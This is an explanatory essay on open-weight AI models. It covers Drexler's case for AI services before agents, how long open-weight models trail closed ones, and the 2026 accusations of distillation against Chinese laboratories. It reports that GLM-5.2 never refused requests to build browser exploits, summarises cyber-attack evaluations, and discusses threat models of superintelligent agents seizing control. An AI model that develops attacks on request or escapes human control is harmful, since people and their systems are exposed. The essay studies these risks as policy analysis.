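# Open-weight AI models, the spread of capabilities and the prospect of a services-only period

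## What a services-only window is and who could end it

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work. The developer produces them by training, in which software feeds a very large body of text, images or other data through a neural network and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A large model has billions of weights, which are saved as a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model, train it further, remove restrictions that the developer put in, or connect it to other software.

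The developer of a closed model keeps the weights file. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe sends the question to computers that OpenAI controls and gets back only an answer, and OpenAI can refuse the request, log it or close the account. A clinic that wants to summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machine. The model's publisher cannot see what the clinic does with it or take the file back.

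Some writers on AI safety hope for a period in which very capable AI exists only as services, which do a bounded job on request and then stop. Agents of the same ability, which pursue goals over many steps on their own, would come later, and people could use this services-only window to prepare for them. The weak point in this hope is capability diffusion, the spread of an AI ability from its first developer to others who copy it, steal it or work it out for themselves. Even if a handful of leading companies kept to services, someone outside the arrangement could still build an agent.

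### Services and agents

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer better known for his work on nanotechnology, gives the fullest statement of the idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes services as delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". *AI Services (CAIS)*, a reference page on the AI forum LessWrong, gives nearly the same description and contrasts services with an agent that carries out open-ended goals over unbounded time.

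Translation is Drexler's standard example of a service. The system takes in text, produces a version in another language, and stops. He chose it because the job is narrow but can draw on broad knowledge. A system will translate a chemistry textbook better if it has learned chemistry, and a novel better if it has a good model of human motives. Even if it knew enough to far outdo any human translator, the job would give it no reason to plan anything beyond the last sentence of the text.

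A self-driving car is an example of an agent. The passenger names a destination, and the car picks a route, brakes for cyclists and finds another way round when a street is closed, without anyone approving each turn. Drexler (2018) used this example in a talk also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, and said he would be inclined to call a system an agent if it plans, interacts with the world, and is best thought of as directed toward goals. Software agents work the same way with files and web pages. For example, a coding agent given a bug report reads the program, edits it, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail.

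Services and agents overlap. "Many services are agent-services," Drexler said in the talk, giving the example of a car that plans and acts but stops when it arrives. He contrasted services with a narrower category, the "AGI agent" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). This is a single system of general ability that acts in the world on broad goals of its own and, in the classic version, keeps rewriting itself to become more capable. He added that no bright line separates safe services from unsafe agents of this kind. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later essay in his newsletter AI Prospects, he applied the same distinction to current products. He wrote that workflows the industry markets as "agentic" organise task-focused behaviour and do not amount to autonomous goal-pursuit. By that standard, many of today's agents are close to services.

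Almost all the answers that follow depend on where one draws the line between services and agents. Drexler's line suits the classic fear in AI safety, that a machine will acquire sweeping aims and pursue them against its makers. Drexler said in the talk that this was worth worrying about but was not the dominant concern, and that what scared him was a growth of capabilities that could serve many purposes, including those of bad actors. His line helps much less with that problem, because a bounded task can be harmful. An instruction to break into one company's network, copy the customer records and stop is bounded in its result, its resources and its time. When asking what careless or hostile people might build, it is more useful to define an agent broadly, as any system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools with little human direction, whether or not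 the goal has an end point.

### Drexler's case for services first

Drexler disagreed with the order of events in a scenario that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the same institute, had popularized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In that scenario, one AI system learns to improve itself, becomes far more capable than people, and confronts people who have no other advanced AI to help them.

Drexler's reasoning starts with AI research and development, which consists of fairly narrow technical tasks such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. If AI can eventually automate human tasks in general, it can automate these too, one at a time, and each automated task speeds up work on the rest. AI technology then improves at an accelerating rate without any single system improving itself. Developers can use the same automated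 tools to create new products, and at some point the available services include developing new services. Such a collection of services can handle any task for which somebody asks for a tool. In that sense it is generally intelligent, although no single system in it has to be. Combining all those functions in a single self-directed agent would be an additional, harder engineering project. So he concluded, in section 29 of the report, that broad superintelligent services "will (or readily could) precede" agents of that level.

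The parenthesis matters because "will" is a forecast about how technology develops, while "readily could" means only that people can choose the order if they want it.

Drexler did not think services would prevent people from building agents. In the same section he wrote that, unless constraints were imposed, any world with comprehensive services could also provide the service of building superintelligent agents. Elsewhere in the report he said that services would lower the barriers to such agents and that, because so many people want to achieve AGI, someone probably will "unless actively prevented". This is in some tension with his claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value over services and that the incentive to build risky ones is therefore remarkably small. The two views are compatible if a few people will build agents for reasons other than usefulness. In Slate Star Codex's *Book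 Review* (2019) of the report, the blogger Scott Alexander similarly writes that Drexler assumes someone will do it eventually, "if only for the lulz".

Safety therefore has to come from how people use the services beforehand, and section 32 of the report sketches a plan. AI systems first play attackers and defenders against each other in simulation, under rules that favour the attackers, to find out what is needed to block every plausible attack with a wide margin. Governments or other institutions then deploy security systems built to that standard and give them far more resources than any attacker could gather. After that, continuous surveillance puts an upper limit on the physical means any untrusted party could have, and security measures stop threats that become visible. Drexler granted that crude versions might need strong interventions or tight limits on what people may own, and hoped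 that better designs would need only milder ones. Even a superintelligent agent that emerged after these preparations might be unable to seize anything.

The sketch depends on what Drexler called "unopposed preparation". Section 32 explains why services can come first but doesn't estimate how long it would take AGI agents to follow. The closest Drexler came to giving a reason for delay was earlier in the report, where he said that AGI agents, unlike services, need conceptual breakthroughs. This delay may not last, because the superintelligent research services that open the window would presumably be good at making such breakthroughs and so would begin to shorten it.

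### Why he expected the capacity to spread

Drexler thought it unlikely that the technology could be confined to a few trusted hands, which would be one way to protect the services-only window. In Section 33, "Competitive AI capabilities will not be boxed", he argued that AI research already goes on in many places, with many tools and for many purposes, so no single system or laboratory is likely to contain more AI capability than the world outside it. "Absent systemic constraints", he wrote, advanced AI will make it possible to build systems that are "radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes". He classed this as a risk from bad actors, and included the classic dangers of AGI agents in it. He also saw an advantage in this spread, because people who can run many different systems of equal strength can use some of them to check the others.

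Drexler did leave room for a different outcome. In section 34, he wrote that if progress accelerates steeply and the tools that drive it are proprietary, wide gaps could open between competing groups and leave strong capabilities with one leader. He also expected that staying competitive in AI development would take large-scale computing resources, which few organisations have. But he saw "substantial reason to think" that affordable, widely available hardware could already run software of superintelligent quality faster than a person works, if anyone had such software. These last two claims explain why the weights matter so much, since they store the product of expensive development in a file that is cheap to copy and may be cheap to use.

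In the 2018 talk, an audience member asked Drexler what the greatest AI threat of the next ten or twenty years would be. He answered that it was instability, including instability caused simply by AI technologies "being diffused" through the economy and politics. One of his examples was an actor who releases a competent hacking system on the world's computers, with results the actor may or may not have intended. That actor would not have to be a leading developer or a party to any agreement.

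### A window and a lead

Discussions of services and agents tend to conflate two conditions. In a services-only window, AI of a given ability exists as services, but nobody has built agents of that ability. A service lead is a weaker condition in which such agents exist, but the services available to defenders are more capable.

Suppose the ability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in the software that hospitals run. While the window is open, a hospital can pay for a service that lists the flaws in its software, and no agent can break in by itself. The window for this ability closes once somebody builds such an agent. The hospital may still be safe if its services have a lead by then, meaning that they find and help repair flaws the agent cannot find.

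A window is a length of time and a lead is a gap in ability. On a graph of ability against time, with one rising line for the defenders' services and a second line below it for the best agents, the window for any given ability is the horizontal distance between the lines and the lead on any given date is the vertical distance. If both lines climb at the same steady rate *r*, then

lead = *r* × length of the window.

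If agents always trail services by six months, the window for each ability closes after six months, but services keep their lead because they continue to gain new abilities. When progress is faster, the same six months amounts to a larger lead in ability. This is a considerable simplification, because defenders can be ahead in some abilities and behind in others. For example, they could be ahead at finding flaws in code and behind at spotting a forged voice on the telephone.

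Drexler's defensive argument depends on the prepared world in section 32 having an advantage in resources and foresight over any agent that appears. It cannot require that agents never exist, because its purpose is to let people live alongside them. Bostrom had defined an AI's "superpowers" as abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, and Drexler replied that an agent surrounded by equally capable services has no such powers. A services-only window is the obvious way to build up the advantage undisturbed, though even then some agents could exist if they were too weak to interfere.

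The lead still has to last as long as preparation takes. A service that can find every flaw in a hospital's software protects nobody until someone installs the repairs, and hospitals are slow to do that. In the later essay, Drexler counted on AI to speed up this part too, by enabling rapid, coordinated deployment of defensive systems on an unprecedented scale. If he is right, a shorter lead would be enough. Whether any realistic lead would be enough depends on how much harder it is to defend than to attack.

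### The two conditions

A services-only window lasts only while the leading developers refrain from building agents of the ability in question and nobody else can build them.

The first condition is a matter of choice, and could be met through agreements, laws, caution or lack of commercial interest. Critics of the services idea have mostly attacked this condition, arguing that people will build agents because they are more useful. Alexander shared this concern. He observed that a service that hands its plan to a person for approval gets less done than an agent that carries the plan out, and he could not see why Drexler thought this would create no pressure to build the agent.

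The second condition concerns capacity, and it would remain a problem even if every leading developer kept its word. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that the Act treats a model, at its core a set of weights, as one component of an AI system, and a system as a particular set-up for using the model. Whether people face a service or an agent depends largely on the set-up. The same weights can sit behind a box for translating text or inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. A developer's promise to offer only services covers the systems it builds, but anyone else who has the weights can build a different system around them. Customers of a closed model can try this too, through the developer's interface, but the developer has a chance to notice and cut them off.

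So the second condition depends on who holds weights of the relevant ability or can produce equivalent ones. An outsider can download them if a developer publishes them, steal them if it does not, train an imitation on a closed model's answers, or wait until the cost of building a comparable model has fallen far enough. A national government can pay for a great deal of computing power and keep the project secret, while a small criminal group probably has to take what it can download. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler listed the "scope of secretly developed or acquired capabilities" among the things that no competitor in AI can be sure of, and expected the uncertainty to persist. A window could therefore close without the defenders learning of it, and they would go on preparing at a pace that assumed it was still open.

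### Where matters stand in December 2026

The first condition has already failed for AI's current abilities, because the leading companies sell agents. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* credits Anthropic's Claude Code with having "defined the era of coding agents", and treats the contest between Anthropic and OpenAI as setting the field's course.

The second condition can hold for a time even where the first does not. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, described a test in which an agent measures a material's thermal properties using a simulator that may have flaws the agent hasn't been told about. The real sample might have a glued joint, for instance, or lose heat through its sides. In the results Clark quoted, only two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, were reliable at their default settings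 when the simulator lacked some of the real physics. Open-weight models were not reliable at any setting. On this task, a person with a downloaded model cannot yet match what the leading companies sell, but it is a single narrow test, and open-weight models tend to catch up within months.

A services-only window could still come about in two ways. First, it could open at a level of ability that AI has not reached. One possible level comes from *Law-Following AI*, a proposal for making AI agents obey the law. The proposal focuses on the agents that companies are trying to build, rather than today's, and these could do anything that a human expert can do at a computer. Developers who had stopped short of that point could in principle offer those abilities as services without building the agents.

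The other possibility is a regime, not yet adopted by anyone, in which the leading companies withdraw the agents they already sell and go back to services. They could do this for closed models because they control the computers that run the agents. They could not withdraw models whose weights are already public, so people could keep using any agents they can build from those models.

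## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Open-weight models usually reach a given level of ability some months after closed models do. This lag gives a first estimate of how long the leading developers could keep an ability to themselves if they offered it only as a service. Most estimates of the lag from 2026 fall between two and seven months. Much of the spread comes from researchers using different tests and different definitions of catching up, so estimates for the same model can differ by months.

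### How to compute a lag

To measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, researchers give both the same tests and score them on one scale. For each open-weight model, they find the first closed model that scored at least as high. The lag is the time between the two release dates.

For example, the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded and tested them. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so the lag was 187 days, or about six months.

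CAISI built its scale from 15 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and 35 models. It used item response theory, a method from human exams that estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. On CAISI's charts, a model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving any given task. The method gives each model a single number, so strength in mathematics can hide weakness in programming.

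CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber ability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. On that scale, the closest match for GLM-5.2 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, a lag of 131 days. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same model that summer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 again did about as well as Opus 4.6 on short tasks. In a long simulated break-in, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a lag of 204 days.

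### The main estimates

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it measured how long ago a closed model had first beaten the score of the best open-weight model then available. The average lag was four months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated an average lag of three months for the period since January 2023.

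In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka used a different general index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and measured each model's lag on the day its weights became public. His most recent cases are Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

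Researchers have studied cyber ability most closely. AISI's 70 short tasks each test a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest suit a data analyst who knows little about security, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. Every model had five attempts at each task. For the long tests, AISI built simulated company networks. In one, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a network of about 20 machines and tries to carry out a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks.

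Epoch AI also has a cyber index, which Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used in October 2026 to place GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the group's findings, includes a test in which models answer questions about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled.

| Source | What the comparison covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
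| Epoch AI | General index, January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, all subjects | 187 days |
| Mozilla | Length of task, September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | General index, Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, cyber | 131 days |
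| AISI | GLM-5.2, short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Nearly 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |

### Whether the lag is shrinking

AISI's results suggest that the lag is shrinking from the 6 to 10 months it had found in internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly, from three months to four, but this is weak evidence of a change. The two averages cover different periods and come from different calculations, and the earlier one had a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The earlier average also included part of 2024 when there was no lag on Epoch AI's index, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched the score of the best closed model. On the index Raschka used, the same model was 71 days behind.

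*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measures how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each era. It finds that this time halved from one era to the next. The second era began on 12 September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched it 8.5 months later with an updated version of its R1 model. In the third era, that of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six.

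This trend is based on three eras, and the figure for the second is open to dispute. Raschka put the original R1, released in January 2025, 130 days behind the closed frontier. o1-preview came out exactly 130 days before R1, on 12 September 2024. So on the index he used, DeepSeek caught up in a little over four months, and the lag did not shorten in the next era.

Cloutier and colleagues' explanation for the pattern may hold up better than the halving. In their account, a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then other developers work out what it did and copy it, partly through distillation (training a model on another model's answers). If so, the lag would be longest just after a new method appears, and an ability that depends on that method could stay exclusive to the company that found it for longer than an average lag suggests.

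Extrapolating the trend has produced at least one wrong prediction. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the same kind of gap to predict when it would close. On the predicted day, by Raschka's count, the best open-weight model scored 337 and the best closed model scored 368. Closed models had passed 337 three months earlier.

### Tests that developers can train for

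A developer can raise a model's score on a public benchmark without making the model much more useful. The training text may include the benchmark's questions, or the developer may train the model on thousands of tasks that closely resemble them. If developers of open-weight models do this more than their closed competitors, public benchmarks will make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI gave this as one reason its estimate of four months may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders cannot see.

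Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the private ones. Part of that difference may come from the testing, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open-weight models on other companies' servers, where setup mistakes can lower the scores.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 include a public and a private programming test. The public one, SWE-bench Verified, requires the model to fix real bugs in well-known software projects. PortBench is CAISI's own unpublished test, in which the model rewrites a working program in another programming language.

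| Model | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (private) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.3% | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 78.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 60.7% |

GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public test and 36 points on the private one. Percentages bunch together near the top of an easy test, so odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) give a fairer comparison. GPT-5.5 has 1.4 times the odds of GLM-5.2 on the public test and 5 times on the private one. This looks like evidence that GLM-5.2 was trained for the public test, but Opus 4.8 has about 2.2 times the odds of GLM-5.2 on both tests. The two tests also call for different work, and GPT-5.5 may be very good at rewriting programs.

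The private test, PortBench, casts doubt on Z.ai's account of GLM-5.2's coding ability. Z.ai placed it roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.7 had come out exactly two months earlier, so this would mean GLM-5.2 was at most two months behind Anthropic's models. On PortBench, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which was already more than four months old.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched in July 2026, had similarly mixed results. It may outscore Claude Fable 5, which came out only about five weeks earlier, on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues selected. They still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, which they attributed largely to the limits of benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. Mozilla also found that Kimi K3's results varied by kind of work. It was within a point of OpenAI's best model on a test of command-line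 work, but Fable 5 led it by 92 points on a chess-style rating of expert-graded professional tasks, equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons.

### Long tasks and complete abilities

The lag on simulated networks matters more for agents than the lag on short tasks, because an agent has to sustain a plan over many steps. In the simulated network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, was five months behind on short tasks, but in the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber ability even at release. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they could not sustain a long plan. If planning is the problem, better scaffolding might help.

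An average score can also hide whether a model has the ability that matters. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 shortly before its weights were due for release. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can. It earns credit for milestones that range from making the program crash to running any code the attacker likes, which gives the attacker control.

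Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. But it never reached the last milestone, while the most capable closed models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Someone trying to use Kimi K3 to take over a computer through these browser flaws would have failed, even though the model appeared to be catching up on average score.

In The Last Ones, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so it was closer to being dangerous than its average suggests. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven attempts out of ten. The lag before an open-weight model can sometimes complete an attack is shorter than the lag before it can do so reliably, and an attacker who can retry cheaply may need only one success. Real networks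 would be harder, because the simulated one has no defenders and doesn't penalise the model for setting off alarms, and its builders made sure that a route through it existed.

A lag in months can be converted into a gap in ability, measured by the length of task that models can handle. If that length doubles every *d* months, a lag of *L* months means that closed models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*d*) times as long as open-weight models can. Mozilla's figure of 4.4 months for the lag, with a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, gives a ratio of 1.74. At that ratio, when the best closed model can do a twelve-hour task, the best open-weight model can do one of about seven hours.

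In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, closed models with a four-month lead can complete tasks 1.8 times as long as open-weight models can, and a seven-month lead raises the ratio to 2.8. Under AISI's previous estimate, a doubling time of eight months, a seven-month lead would give a ratio of only 1.8. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then exceeded even the faster trend. Defenders' lead in ability could therefore grow even if open-weight models take less time to catch up.

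### What counts as catching up

Scores are uncertain, so researchers have to decide how close an open-weight model must come to count as level with a closed one. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random samples of its benchmark results, and counted the two as level if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is generous to open-weight models, because they can count as level despite a lower score. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5, but the margin of error on each score was several points. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

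The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared in the meantime. The lag grows by a day every day between such releases, so averaging over every day gives a longer lag than averaging over release days alone.

The lag measured on the day an open-weight model is released is the shortest wait for anything that model can do. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 on 1 September, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 323 on 9 June. Unless another open-weight model reached 323 before Kimi K3.1 Pro, open-weight models took 148 days to match that lower score, more than twice the 64 days that Raschka gives for the release. These longer waits are also useful for estimating how long a particular ability will stay closed.

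All these methods measure the lag only for levels that open-weight models have already reached. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 368 had no measured lag on 3 December, because no open-weight model had matched it. Open-weight models could take a year to reach an unusually hard level, and the average would not reflect that delay until one of them did. AISI warned that its figure of four to seven months did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

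### How hard the testers try

A model's score depends on the instructions and tools it gets and on how much text it may produce while working. Researchers call getting a model to do its best "elicitation". AISI made no special elicitation effort for the open-weight models and thought its tests probably underestimated them slightly. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse in mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench was 21% in CAISI's report of early July and 24% in the joint report two weeks later, a noticeable difference given that Kimi K3 led it by only eight points.

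When AISI raised the limit on how much text the models could process from 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) to 50 million, and used all 96 of its short tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. Limited elicitation is therefore unlikely to explain a lag of several months. But people can keep improving the set-up around a downloaded model indefinitely, so it may later exceed its release-day score.

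CAISI ran the capability tests on versions of the closed models with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, so that the models would refuse less. The public gets versions with those safeguards on. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to develop attacks on ten of the browser flaws, it never refused. A criminal may find an open-weight model that is several months behind more useful than a closed model that blocks the request.

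### Models that laboratories have not released

Most of these lags start on the day a closed model became publicly available, but its developer had the model before then. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They also suppose that Anthropic finished training its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5. By Raschka's count, Amazon Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5. If the supposition about Mythos is right, 289 days, or more than nine months, passed between the end of its training and the day anyone could download a model of similar ability.

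Measuring the lag from public release leaves out models that never go on general sale, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected defenders. In CAISI's July tests, Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the comparison, and 21% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic researchers measured the lag from the announcement instead. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported, five months after Mythos Preview was announced, that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own, though its overall cyber score may still have been lower.

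Cloutier and colleagues replied that closed companies have always held models back for testing, so the delays do not explain why the lag seems to be shrinking. The delays do make the lag longer in every period. But the extra months help hospitals and software companies prepare for the spread of a model's abilities only if the developer goes beyond testing and uses the unreleased model for defence or lets defenders use it.

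Developers of open-weight models also have their models before the public does. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, but it must have had a working model for some time before the launch. Alibaba, which has published many models, offers some of its newer ones only through its own interface. How far Moonshot and Alibaba trail the leading American companies depends on their own best internal models, which outsiders cannot test. If the public lag is six months, the lag for these two companies, or for a government that can call on them, could be noticeably shorter.

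## Distillation: training a model on another model's answers

A company that keeps a model's weights secret still sells the model's answers, and a competitor can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Researchers call the model that produces the answers the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. In 2026, American companies and government agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on a very large scale. If distillation is the main reason that open-weight models trail by only a few months, the leading companies could lengthen the lag by changing what they sell, but this would achieve little if other developers could keep up without distillation.

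### From prompts to a trained student

The student's developer first chooses tasks, sends them to the teacher as prompts and saves the replies. For a maths problem, the reply may be just the answer, or it may include the reasoning that led to it. For a programming job, it may be a full record of an agent at work, with the files it opened, the commands it ran, the error messages it got and what it tried next. The developer then filters the replies, for example by running the code and discarding whatever fails, and trains the student to reproduce the rest.

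Language models write one token at a time, and at each step they give every possible next token a probability. Training adjusts the student's weights, θ, so that the teacher's text becomes more probable. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's reply of *T* tokens, *y*₁ to *y*_T, the training software tries to minimise

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Here p_θ is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher produced at that point. The loss is zero if the student assigns a probability of 1 to every token the teacher produced, and it rises as those probabilities fall.

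Distillation originally meant something more demanding, in which the student learns the teacher's whole set of probabilities at each step. If *q* is the teacher's probability for each token *v* in the vocabulary, the loss becomes

L_full(θ) = − Σₜ Σᵥ q(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) log p_θ(*v* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁).

Suppose the teacher is completing "take the tablets with" and gives "food" a probability of 70% and "water" 25%. A student that sees these probabilities learns from this one sentence that "water" is a reasonable alternative, while a student that sees only the word "food" would need many more samples to learn that. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed companies' interfaces do not reveal enough for this technical form of distillation. Competitors therefore have to work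 from text. The full probabilities are available to a company that shrinks its own large model into a cheaper one, and to anyone whose teacher is an open-weight model.

The records have become much longer as models have learned to reason at length. RLHF Book's *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* lists Stanford Alpaca, a 2023 training set, at 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

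### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid this use. It said the three campaigns targeted Claude's most distinctive abilities: agentic reasoning, tool use and coding. The same month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways to systematically harvest outputs from OpenAI's models.

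Anthropic then accused Alibaba in June of the "largest known distillation attack", as quoted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026). By September, Anthropic had named seven laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), including Z.ai under its Chinese name, Zhipu.

| Laboratory | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
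| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count; bought records from resellers |

These counts measure how heavily the laboratories used Claude, not how much their models learned from it. Anthropic said that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's replies as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up records it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems.

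The US government made its own accusation in September, in a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They described distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, to extract reasoning that OpenAI's models leave out of their final answers. OpenAI linked parts of the operation to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

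The accused companies have said little in reply. None of the three laboratories named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from an American think tank, mentions that Alibaba denied a separate allegation about the supply of chips. After US officials accused Moonshot in July of building Kimi K3 on stolen work, researchers quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited the model's technical innovations.

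Nearly all the figures come from companies that compete with the accused, and Anthropic also uses them to argue for export controls on chips. Some evidence comes from outside these companies. Lambert observed that Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude, as one would expect if they were trained on Claude's text. Analysts have also compared the words that different models overuse, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's as a source of training data. It is hard to doubt that some distillation took place, but this evidence doesn't show how much it helped.

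### How much of the short lag it explains

The agencies inferred the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This reasoning is weak because a company may use a cheap method heavily without depending on it. Some of their details also look wrong. Their list of the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which had come out by mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025.

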